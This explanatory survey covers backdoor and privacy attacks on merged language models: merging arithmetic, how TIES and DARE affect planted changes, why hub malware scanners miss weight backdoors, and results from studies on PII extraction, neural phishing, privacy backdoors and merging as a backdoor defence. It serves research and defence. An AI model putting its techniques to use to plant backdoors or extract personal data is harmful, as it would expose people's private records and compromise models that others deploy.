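# Privacy and backdoor attacks on merged language models

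## How model merging works and who takes part in it

Model merging combines several language models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model answers. The models must all be versions of the same original model, and the merge usually needs no further training. People use merging to give one model the skills of several. For example, a company might merge a model trained on its own correspondence with one that is good at mathematics. Every model included changes the final weights, so anyone who supplies one can change how the merged model behaves. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen word or phrase, or to make the merged model reveal personal data that someone else's model has memorised.

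### Task vectors and the merging formula

Most developers start from a base model, which a large laboratory has pre-trained on a large amount of text, rather than train a language model from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little longer on a smaller collection, such as medical questions or a firm's emails. This shifts the weights slightly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each large weight matrix, the adapter holds two thin matrices, whose product has the same shape as the large matrix and is added to it. Meta's Llama-2-7B has an internal width of 4,096, so a square matrix of that width holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers for the same matrix, or 0.4% as many.

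Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model leaves the task vector, a list of every change that fine-tuning made, with one number per weight. An adapter, once multiplied out, is a task vector too. Merging adds these vectors back to the base:

merged model = base model + λ₁ × task vector₁ + λ₂ × task vector₂ + …

Each λ is a merging coefficient, which sets how strongly one task vector counts. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) writes the formula this way and keeps the coefficients between 0 and 1, but other work goes higher. *DARTS* (2026), which merges three descendants of Llama-2-7B (one each for instruction following, mathematics and code), tries values from 0.3 to 1.0 for the plain sum and up to 1.5 for some of the variants below. The coefficients are chosen by the merging party (whoever runs the merge), not by the suppliers,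 and *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of the attacker on this. A supplier cannot know in advance how much a contributed model will count, and a small coefficient weakens a backdoor along with everything else in the vector.

The sum makes sense only if all the vectors start from the same point. Networks trained separately can store the same skill in different weights, so adding them weight by weight would mix weights with unrelated functions. *Model Merging* (2026) therefore restricts merging to fine-tuned versions of one base model. These tend to lie in the same "basin", a region of possible weights where one can move between models without much loss of quality. All 27 models in its experiments descend from Mistral-7B.

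### What each method does to a contributed model

Simple averaging takes the mean of the models' weights. This is the formula above with every coefficient set to one divided by the number of models, so a merge of ten models adds each task vector at a tenth of its strength. Task arithmetic lets the merging party choose the coefficients. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, set them all to 1, which adds each task vector at full strength. A coefficient of −1 would subtract a skill instead.

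SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, merges two models by interpolating between their weights along an arc rather than a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 (all of the first model) to 1 (all of the second), the first model's weights are multiplied by sin((1−t)Ω)/sin Ω and the second's by sin(tΩ)/sin Ω. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) applies this to each block of weights separately and then rescales the block to its original size. Two lightly fine-tuned versions of the same base model have nearly parallel weights, so Ω is very small and the two factors are close to 1−t and t. SLERP therefore treats a contributed task vector much as a weighted average would. The larger practical difference is that SLERP can merge only two models. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) lists it as the only one of its five methods with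 that limit.

TIES deals with conflicts between task vectors. It first trims each vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the others to zero. For every weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total, and discards any change with the opposite sign. Finally, it averages what is left, though descriptions of this step differ. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on backdoors that become active only after a merge, describes dividing by the number of models that agree with the chosen sign, while Hitit and colleagues divide by the total number of models.

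In an example with three weights, two contributors supply vectors A and B. Task arithmetic uses a coefficient of 0.5 for each vector. TIES keeps the two largest changes in each vector and adds the resulting average to the base with a coefficient of 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Task vector A | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Task vector B | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
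| Merged by task arithmetic | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Merged by TIES, average over models that agree | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Merged by TIES, average over all models | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The contributors agree on the first weight, and all the methods give the same result. TIES returns the third weight to its base value because both changes were too small to survive trimming. The contributors changed the second weight in opposite directions. Task arithmetic lets these changes partly cancel (half of −0.4 plus half of +0.8 is +0.2), whereas TIES discards A's change because the total is positive. If A came from an attacker whose backdoor depended on that weight, TIES would have removed that part of the backdoor. If the attacker had supplied B, the first version of TIES would have kept the planted change at +0.8, twice the +0.4 that B contributes under task arithmetic. A method designed to reduce interference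 can therefore hinder or help an attack, depending on the size of the planted changes and how the other contributors changed the same weights.

Before the merge, DARE drops a share p of the changes in a task vector at random and divides the rest by 1−p, which keeps the expected value of each change the same. At a drop rate of one half, A's +0.6 becomes either 0 or +1.2. This works in a large model because each output depends on many weights and the random errors mostly cancel. *Souper-Model* (2025) states the underlying assumption that most of a task vector is dispensable. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* uses the name DARE in its own tests for removing the smallest 20% of changes. The difference matters to an attacker because random dropping preserves small planted changes on average, while trimming by size deletes them. Users also often apply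 DARE first and then merge with TIES.

Adapters can be merged in the same ways. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) merged LoRA adapters by averaging, by TIES and by DARE, and accuracy fell under all three as the number of adapters rose. Averaging the adapters' two thin matrices separately gives a different result from averaging the products of those matrices, because it also multiplies one contributor's first matrix by another's second, which adds changes that neither contributor trained.

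Newer merging methods have not replaced the older ones. Hitit and colleagues took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, merged random subsets of two to twelve, and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. Among the methods they tried, only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, and the gain was generally under 1% averaged over all tasks. TIES stayed close to the base model, but they ran it with a coefficient of 0.1 and kept only the top tenth of each vector, settings that allow little change. *Souper-Model* reports that TIES and DARE badly damaged the ability to use software tools, and that plain averaging of well-chosen models was more stable. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* calls the combination of DARE and TIES state of the art but acknowledges that simple averaging sometimes performs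 better. An attacker who wants a planted behaviour to survive merging therefore cannot count on the victim using any particular method.

### Why people merge, and how many do

Merging is attractive mostly because it takes fewer resources than training. Training one model on several tasks takes processor time and the training data for every task, while merging takes the weight files and a free program such as mergekit, which *DARTS* and Hitit and colleagues both used. Hitit and colleagues also point out that organisations accumulate dozens of fine-tuned models for different purposes, which merging lets them reuse. Merging can also appeal to parties who want to pool what they have learned from records they could not share, because the original data never has to change hands. The privacy attacks target the assumption that this makes merging safe.

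Most of the models come from Hugging Face, a company that runs the largest public repository of machine-learning models. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. It also found that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% before 2022 to 39%. A single model family can supply many candidates for merging. Hugging Face counted over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. theCUBE Research cites reports of more than 151,000, and Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) published in August, is above 300,000. These counts evidently measure different things. Qwen also comes in many sizes and versions, so only a fraction of these models share a base and could be merged together.

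It is harder to say how many models are themselves merges. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges "considerably more rare" than other kinds of derivative. Merges are much more common among models that compete for attention. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) used a set of 143 models to study how ancestry predicts performance, and 81 of them were merges. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. It also measured a model's influence by the downloads of its descendants, and merged language models scored 30% higher on average than their unmerged siblings. These figures all date from 2025 and depend on what uploaders chose to declare.

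Uploaders declare little about their models. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. The two studies disagree about how many models have a model card, a short document that describes a model and its uses. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues put the share without one at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. The 67% figure is better supported because it comes with a count of 1.25 million cards. But Laufer and colleagues also found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models carry wording typical of automatic generation. Someone choosing a model to merge will often know little about it beyond its benchmark scores and popularity.

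### What the hubs check

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file for malware each time an uploader changes a repository, and warns users if it finds an unsafe one. The danger is that some file formats, above all Python's pickle, can carry code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the security firm JFrog describes a tool that analyses any code inside a model file for signs of malicious use. Its *Third-party scanner* page on a second firm, Protect AI, describes that firm's scanner for pickle, Keras and similar exploits. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file on the hub with an updated version of the antivirus engine ClamAV.

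A backdoor in a language model needs no code. It consists of ordinary numbers in a weight file, so a scanner that searches for malicious programs won't find it. None of these documents describes a test of what a model outputs. Guo and colleagues likewise write that the hub does not strictly review the models themselves, so a malicious user can upload one.

### The two arrangements that the attacks assume

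In the setting that Guo and colleagues study, the victim is the user who merges the models. This user has fine-tuned a model on private data and wants to add a skill, such as mathematics. The user downloads a stranger's model with the same architecture from a public hub, merges it with the private model, and puts the result on a website as a chatbot. The stranger is the attacker, who from then on has only black-box access, meaning they can send questions to the website and read the answers but cannot see the weights or the private data.

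First, someone must choose the attacker's model for a merge. This is hard to achieve on Hugging Face, where, by the company's count, about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. To be chosen, the model must be good at something people want. The attacker must also find the website where the merged model ends up.

In the other arrangement, several contributors each fine-tune a model on their own data and hand it to an organisation that they all trust. The organisation merges the models and offers the result through an interface, and the contributors never see one another's weights. The attacker is one of the contributors, and the attack could reach the private data of all the others. Zhang and colleagues study a similar arrangement, in which several participants each supply a model and the merging party alone picks the algorithm and the coefficients. The attacker controls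 a single task vector without knowing which others will be merged with it. They mention "Merging-as-a-Service" as a sign that merging has become an industry. They also give the defender a real advantage by assuming it can inspect the weights of every submission before the merge.

### Terms for the attacks and their results

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or, in models that process images, a small image patch. Zhang and colleagues give the keyword "Magic" as an example. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary benchmarks do not expose the backdoor.

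Data extraction means querying a model so that it outputs text from its training data. Attacks on merged models usually target personal data (PII), such as names, email addresses or phone numbers. An attacker who already knows part of a document, such as a sentence from a court record with the name blanked out, may ask the model to fill the gap. Membership inference only tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data. This can still do harm, since finding someone's record in a clinic's training set reveals that the person was a patient. Training with differential privacy is meant to bound this kind of leak by limiting the influence of any single record. Established membership tests rely on the probabilities that a model assigns to words, but the website in the first arrangement shows only text.

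The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. For a backdoor, the attempts are inputs that contain the trigger. For data extraction, Guo and colleagues divide the number of correctly recovered items by the number of samples. A rate of 20% would be low for a backdoor but alarming for the extraction of email addresses. Exact match, the strictest test of whether an extraction succeeded, counts an output only if it is identical to the true value, so an address with one wrong letter fails. The test cannot distinguish a memorized address from a lucky guess, and such guesses are possible because many firms build their addresses from first and last names by a fixed rule.

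Researchers usually score membership inference by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of training texts correctly flagged against the share of other texts wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging varies. The AUC equals the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1, so an AUC of 0.6 is only a little better than guessing.

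## Data extraction and backdoor attacks before merging, 2017 to 2024

Attacks on merged models draw on older research on data extraction and on backdoors. By 2022 researchers had begun to combine the two, tampering with models to make them leak more of their training data.

### Extracting text from a finished model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. Training raises the probability of sequences that appear in the training data, so a passage the model has memorised gets an unusually high probability. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack based on this, in which the attacker generates a lot of text and then ranks it by how likely the model is to have memorised it.

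Their target was GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 200,000 passages by each of three methods. The most productive method prompted the model with a few words from other web pages. They then ranked the passages by six measures. The simplest is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well. It works badly alone, because GPT-2 also predicts repetitive and commonplace text well. Of 100 passages that were generated from an empty prompt and ranked highly by perplexity, only 9 were memorised. Ranking passages by comparing their perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink them raised this to 59, because repetitive text also compresses well and can be identified that way.

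Carlini and colleagues inspected 1,800 passages across all the combinations and, with help from GPT-2's developers, identified 604 as memorised. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 16 gave a private person's contact details. The attacker needs only the model's probabilities for any text, with no knowledge of the training data, but cannot choose whose details the model outputs.

Later attacks targeted particular people. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) prompted models with short phrases that contain a person's name and stop where the email address would follow. The attacker needs only the name, but in a stronger version the attacker also knows some correct pairs of names and addresses and places them before the phrase as examples. Lukas and colleagues (2023) studied the gap-filling attack, in which the attacker uses the surrounding words to recover a missing name or other detail.

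Nasr and colleagues (2023) moved on to models in commercial use. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), they extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and got past ChatGPT's safety training with a "divergence" attack, which makes the chatbot depart from its usual way of answering. The paper also reports that earlier experiments found more memorisation when the model was larger, when a text was repeated more often in the training data, and when the query included a longer piece of context.

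### How often extraction succeeds

The most systematic figures for personal data come from *PII-Scope*, a benchmark by Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024; appeared at a conference in 2025). They ran the main attacks on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose training data includes the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from an energy company. They also attacked a copy of GPT-J that they had fine-tuned on the bodies of those emails.

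The test set researchers had been using contained 3,333 people from outside Enron whose addresses appear in the emails. These people shared only 404 email domains, and 30 domains covered almost 45% of them. An attacker with a few sample addresses could therefore already know the domain of a target's address, and the part before the @ often follows a predictable pattern. To fix this, Nakka and colleagues first kept one person per domain and removed unclear names. They then gave the attacker 64 of the remaining people as known examples and tested on the other 308.

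| What the attacker has, besides access to the model | Queries per person | GPT-J, best single query | GPT-J, all queries | Fine-tuned GPT-J, best single query | Fine-tuned GPT-J, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| The name and other people's addresses, used as examples | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 27.9% | 60.4% |
| The name, other people's addresses and the model's weights | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% | 31.2% | 53.6% |
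| The name and text that preceded other people's addresses | 256 | 8.8% | 26.0% | 29.9% | 58.4% |
| The text that preceded the target's own address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 49.6% | 73.1% |

In the columns for all queries, an attack succeeds if the correct address turns up even once. An attacker who knows only a name could therefore have up to 256 candidate addresses per person, and would still have to find the right one by ranking them or sending test emails. The single-query columns also overstate what an attacker could achieve, because they show the best result among the prompts tried, and an attacker could not know in advance which prompt that would be. Success rates depend heavily on the prompt. Changing the borrowed text in the fourth row, for example, moved the rate by up to 8 percentage points.

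Fine-tuning made a larger difference than any extra knowledge the attacker had. An attacker who knew only the target's name did better against the fine-tuned model (20.8% from one query) than one who had the target's own preceding text did against the original (15.6%). Pythia, another model trained on the same data, showed the same pattern, with the name-only attack rising from 10.1% to 46.4% over 256 queries. The higher figures are more relevant to merging because people merge fine-tuned models, often ones tuned on small private collections. Nakka and colleagues also tested an attacker who can verify addresses and adds each confirmed one to the known examples. Over ten rounds, this raised the average success rate against the original GPT-J from 4–7% to 8–10.5%, depending on the prompt.

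### Membership tests and the probabilities they need

Membership inference starts from the same observation as extraction, that a model finds its training texts easier to predict. The usual measure is the loss, the average surprise per word. For a text x of n words,

L(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + …]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Perplexity is the exponential of this number.) The simplest test declares x a training text if L(x) falls below a threshold. It fails for the reason that perplexity failed Carlini and colleagues: a stock phrase has a low loss whether or not the model saw it in training.

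A reference-model test corrects for this by taking the loss of a second model that has not seen the private data and subtracting the target model's loss. Suppose a sentence from a clinic's letter has a loss of 2.0 under the clinic's model and 3.5 under the public model that the clinic fine-tuned. The gap of 1.5 suggests that the clinic's model learned the sentence during fine-tuning. A greeting with losses of 0.9 and 1.0 is easy for both models to predict, and the small gap is not evidence that the clinic's model learned it from the private data. The attacker needs a suitable reference model, and the base model is an obvious choice when it is public.

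The neighbourhood test, which Mattern and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not need a second model. The attacker makes slightly altered copies of the text, for instance by replacing single words with plausible alternatives, and subtracts the loss of the original from the average loss of the copies. A large difference suggests that the model has memorised the text, because a model that had only learned to write similar text should predict the copies about as well as the original. Carlini and colleagues had used a cruder test of the same kind, comparing each passage with a lowercase copy.

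Both tests require L(x), which depends on the probability of every word in a text that the attacker chose. A chatbot website does not show these probabilities. An attacker could try to estimate one by asking the same question many times and counting how often the word appears, but a word with a probability of one in a million would take millions of queries to appear even once or twice. Papers often call an attack "black-box" even when the attacker can read probabilities or losses, which such a website does not reveal. Some more recent tests need even more access. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses a model's attention signals, the internal values that determine how strongly each word draws on the others, and only someone who holds the weights can read them.

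### Backdoors from street signs to adapters

Backdoor research began with images. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published BadNets, in which they trained a network to recognise street signs and taught it to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker. The network still classified signs without the sticker correctly. They used data poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer, and the network learns that pairing during ordinary training. The attacker must control part of the training data or the whole training process, and later be able to present the trigger.

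Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors activated by trigger words in pre-trained language models and showed that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning for a new task. The attacker controls the weights that the victim downloads and needs no access to the victim's data, though knowing the task in advance helps. LoRA adapters made backdoors even easier to distribute. An attacker can train a backdoor into an adapter and publish it, and anyone who adds the adapter to the base model also installs the backdoor. *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (2024) examined this risk in shared adapters.

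These attacks make a model give a wrong or harmful answer, but the same kind of tampering can also expose data. According to *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that mislabelled examples in a training set make it easier to infer which other records the set contains. The attacker had to be able to write to the victim's training data, which is a strong assumption when the victim is a hospital or a law firm.

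### Teaching a model to memorise secrets

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes "neural phishing", an attack that does not require the attacker to see the victim's data or the model's weights. In its scenario, a company fine-tunes a public model on its employees' emails and internal documents. Before this happens, the attacker places a few dozen harmless-looking sentences in the model's pre-training data, for example by putting them on a website that the developer's crawler will collect. Each sentence resembles the context in which a secret might appear, such as a short biography, and ends with a made-up card or identity number. The model learns from these sentences to memorise the digits that follow such a context. When the company later fine-tunes it on a real number, the model memorises that too, and the attacker retrieves it with a similar prompt.

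In the standard test, Panda and colleagues used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and a 12-digit secret that appeared twice in the fine-tuning data. They counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits, and repeated each measurement with at least 100 freshly trained models. Without planted sentences, they never extracted a secret. With 50 planted sentences on random topics, they succeeded about 10% of the time. The rate was much higher when the attacker knew roughly what kind of text came before the secret. It reached 40% when the secret followed a user's biography and the attacker planted biographies of Alexander Hamilton. An attacker who knew the exact preceding text succeeded about two-thirds of the time with only 25 planted sentences, though the researchers present this as an upper bound rather than a realistic case.

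The model could memorise the made-up digits and repeat them instead of the secret. Panda and colleagues largely avoided this by inserting the word "not" before the digits. They also found that an attacker who does not know the exact words before the secret can do better than one who does. Randomly changing details such as the name, age and employer in the final prompt increased the success rate, which suggests that the model ties the secret to a general kind of context rather than a fixed sequence of words. Removing duplicates from the training data did not prevent the attack, because the attacker can make every planted sentence different.

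Most of these tests favoured the attacker by placing the planted sentences shortly before the secret and allowing queries immediately after the model trained on it. When the researchers inserted 50 sentences a third of the way through pre-training and then trained on 10,000 batches of clean text before introducing the secret, the success rate was still about 30%. For a model that had finished pre-training, it was nearly 10%. Extraction failed completely if training continued on other text for 1,000 steps after the model had seen the secret, so the attack works best against a company that stops training soon after the model sees the sensitive records.

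In all these experiments, the planted sentences came before the secret. Panda and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that the model may forget the secret if it learns similar sentences afterwards.

### Tampering with the weights of a model that the victim will train

Other researchers assumed that victims download models from strangers, and so gave the attacker control of the weights. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning a tampered model can leak the training data at a much higher rate than fine-tuning a normal one. They tested this on language models and on models that combine text with images. According to Rashid and colleagues, Wen and Marchyok's attacker lowers the model's loss in advance on the texts whose membership in the training data is in question. The drawback is that the model then overfits all of these texts, including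 those the victim never uses.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, built traps that store individual training examples in the weights. The idea rests on how training updates a single unit of a network. The unit multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a number b. One training step on one example changes them by

change in w = −η × g × x  and  change in b = −η × g

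where η is the learning rate and g measures how much the unit contributed to the error. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the input itself. In a normal model thousands of examples update the same unit, and their traces mix. The attacker therefore sets the unit so that it responds to few inputs and shuts off after one update, which preserves a single example. To read the trap, the attacker must compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, so Rashid and colleagues object that the method assumes access to the victim's finished weights. A company that offers its model only through a website would not give this away.

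Rashid and colleagues, of Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) and Pennsylvania State University, designed an attack for someone who can only query the finished model. Training on slightly altered copies of each example as well as the original is known to reduce overfitting, and the attack does the opposite. Before releasing the model, the attacker raises its loss on altered copies of the target texts, a procedure otherwise used to make models forget data. When the victim then fine-tunes on the originals, the model fits them more tightly than it otherwise would. Raising the loss without limit would ruin the model, so the attacker stops before the model's loss on 500 ordinary Wikipedia passages exceeds a set bound.

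To test membership, the attacker must have the full texts when tampering with the model and must later have access to the fine-tuned model's loss. To extract data, the attacker needs only the model's text output but must have the beginning of each target text, by default the first 20%. An attacker could plausibly have the beginnings of forms and standard letters, but this is much less plausible for private messages.

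The membership attack worked well on Llama-2-7B when the victim updated all the weights. On Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 pieces of personal data, the best attack on an untampered model reached an AUC of 0.85, and tampering raised this to 0.96. Tampering also increased extraction of the personal data from 8 to 32 of 500 test sequences, though extraction remained rare. If the victim trained a LoRA adapter instead, the attack recovered 5 of 500, and with a compressed form of LoRA it recovered none. Repetition had the largest effect. When each sequence occurred ten times in the training data, the attack recovered 402. Rashid and colleagues call the tampering stealthy because the model's quality barely changed. This is true for their news data, where perplexity rose from 16.0 to at most 16.3. On the text with personal data it rose from 9.2 to about 11, a clear loss, although a victim without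 an untampered model for comparison might miss it.

### Whether differential privacy stops the attack

Differential privacy puts a number, ε, on the limit to any single record's influence. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The victim enforces the limit by capping each example's influence on an update and adding random noise. In principle this also protects a victim who starts from a tampered model, because the attacker fixed the starting weights before the victim's records came into play. But the strength of the protection depends on ε. At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula alone rules out very little.

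Rashid and colleagues tested their attack at ε = 10 and ε = 50 and without protection.

| | No protection | ε = 50 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership AUC, untampered model, loss test | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Membership AUC, tampered model, reference-model test | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Sequences extracted, untampered model | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequences extracted, tampered model | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Perplexity of the untampered model (lower is better) | about 68 | about 97 | about 101 |

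Differential privacy removed most of the leak. At ε = 10, the untampered model leaked almost nothing, while the tampered one still allowed membership guesses somewhat better than chance. Those guesses were of limited use for identifying particular training texts, because at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of outside texts, the test caught only 1.4% of the training texts. The two membership rows use different tests, so part of the gap may come from the reference model.

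The researchers conclude that the protection makes the model almost unusable, and therefore doubt its value. Their data only weakly support such a general claim. The unprotected model in this test already had a perplexity of about 68, whereas the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 in their main experiments reached 16 or lower, so the test is little evidence of how much the protection would degrade a model that worked well to begin with. They also did not try stronger protection, with an ε below 10, to see whether the remaining leak disappears.

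### When the attacker trains after the victim

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) instead attacked models that had already learned personal data. The attacker fine-tunes such a model further, through a paid service such as OpenAI's, to recover details that it seems to have forgotten during later training. The attacker needs a few genuine pairs from the original training data, such as names with their email addresses, and ten can be enough. Training on these pairs makes the model better at recalling others of the same kind.

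To see why, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on pairs of names and addresses, then on Wikipedia text until it could no longer recall them, and compared its internal values at each stage. The later training had mostly changed the last layer, while the earlier layers still held much of what the model had learned about the pairs. Fine-tuning on as little as 0.1% of the pairs restored the model's recall of most of the others.

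With 30 known pairs, the attack recovered over 35% of the email addresses in the Enron data from the largest GPT-2 model. That figure may overstate memorisation, because many of the addresses belong to Enron staff and follow directly from the person's name. When Chen and colleagues excluded Enron's own addresses, the rate fell to 3.7%. For social security numbers, which can't be guessed from a username, it was 2.1%. These lower rates are still about 20 to 30 times those without fine-tuning, so the attack does recover memorised data. The researchers also extracted 699 of 1,000 target addresses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo after fine-tuning it on 10 Enron pairs, though predictable addresses may account for part of that result too.

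This order is closer to merging than that of the other privacy attacks. If T(start, D) stands for the weights that result from training on data D from a given start, θ₀ for the base model and A for the attacker's change to the weights, the two situations are:

victim trains a tampered model: T(θ₀ + A, D)

victim merges in a tampered model: θ₀ + λ₁ × (T(θ₀, D) − θ₀) + λ₂ × A

In the first line of work, the attacker's change is present throughout training and can influence what the model memorises, whereas in merging the victim's task vector is complete before the attacker's model arrives. The attacks by Panda and colleagues and by Rashid and colleagues made the victim's model memorise more, but an attacker who supplies a model for merging can only make the merged model more likely to output what it already holds. Unlike the attacker in *The Janus Interface*, this attacker also cannot fine-tune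 the victim's model, and has to prepare the supplied model from the public base model without seeing how the private data changed the weights. The phishing model that Guo and colleagues built in 2025 has to work under these limits, and *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows only the base model and the target's name.

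## The first backdoors built to survive merging, 2024

At the start of 2024, there was good reason to think that merging weakens backdoors. Task arithmetic often multiplies each task vector by a coefficient of about 0.3, which shrinks a planted behaviour along with the rest of the attacker's vector. The other contributors' vectors don't restore the backdoor, because their models were never trained on the trigger.

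A toy case shows how a backdoor can disappear. Suppose a classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. The margin of the attacker's label is its score minus the highest score among the other labels, so the classifier picks it only when the margin is above zero. On inputs with the trigger, the base model has a margin of −2 for the attacker's label. The attacker's task vector adds 5 at full strength and proportionally less at a lower coefficient λ:

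margin = −2 + 5λ

Without the attacker's vector, the margin is −2. The vector adds 5 when the merging coefficient λ is 1, as in the attacker's model alone, so the margin is +3 and the backdoor fires. In a merge with λ = 0.3, the margin is −0.5 and the merged model answers normally. The backdoor fires only when λ is above 0.4. For it to survive at λ = 0.3, the vector would have to add more than 6.7 (2 divided by 0.3) at full strength. In an average of ten models, where λ is 0.1, the vector would have to add more than 20.

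Real networks do not respond in exact proportion, and margins differ from input to input, so a real backdoor fades gradually as the coefficient falls. But the formula shows that an attacker can strengthen the backdoor by making the shift of 5 larger, or by finding a trigger that already pushes the base model towards the attacker's label, which raises the −2. Researchers published attacks based on both ideas in 2024.

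### Merging as a way to remove backdoors

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, used dilution as a defence. They planted backdoors in copies of BERT, a small language model that people fine-tune to classify text, by poisoning 20% of the training examples. They then averaged the weights of each backdoored model with those of other models. The defender does not need training data, and does not need to know the trigger or which model has a backdoor.

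Their main test used sentences from film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. All five attacks aimed to make it answer "negative". The table gives the ASR for each.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | Merge of all five backdoored models and a clean one | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
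| A fixed sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Many words that hint at the label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Even a clean model mistakenly gives some of these inputs the attacker's label, so the last column is roughly the lowest rate a defence could reach. The six-model merge came close to that rate for most triggers, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

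Five of the six models in that merge had backdoors. Merging still worked as a defense because each backdoor had its own trigger, so for any given trigger, the other five models behaved like clean ones. Leaving out the clean model made little difference. The same reasoning suggests that merging would dilute a backdoor much less if one attacker supplied several models with the same trigger, but these experiments didn't test that case.

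Merging in more clean models greatly weakened the backdoor. When Arora and colleagues merged the rare-word model with one clean model trained on a different collection of film reviews, the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, cut this to 13.1%. The toy case shows the same pattern, with a margin of +0.5 when two models are averaged and −0.75 when four are. Training length also mattered. A backdoored model trained for nine passes over its data kept an ASR of 67.3% when merged with a clean model trained for three. The longer-trained model had presumably moved further from the base, so averaging left more of its backdoor in place.

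Merging also largely removed backdoors from larger language models. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models fine-tuned with LoRA, it reduced the success rate of the rare-word attack on film reviews to 7.0% and 5.0%, respectively. The researchers also downloaded a backdoored text-generating model from a public competition on detecting backdoors. Its trigger made it output a malicious string 98.5% of the time, and averaging it with one clean model reduced this to 2.0%. The merged model was worse than the clean one at ordinary tasks but better than the backdoored one. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8, the merged model 55.5 and the backdoored model 50.0.

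The choice of merging method made little difference when all the models were trained on the same dataset. On the film reviews, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 23.1% after averaging and 22.8% after TIES. Merging removed the backdoor less completely on QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage answers a question. The mean ASR there was 26.5%, compared with 15.4% for a clean model.

The defender must find other models with the same architecture that do the same job, which may be difficult for an unusual task. A more serious limit is that the attackers designed all these backdoors for models the victim would use alone, without preparing for a merge.

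### Why ordinary backdoors fail in merged image models

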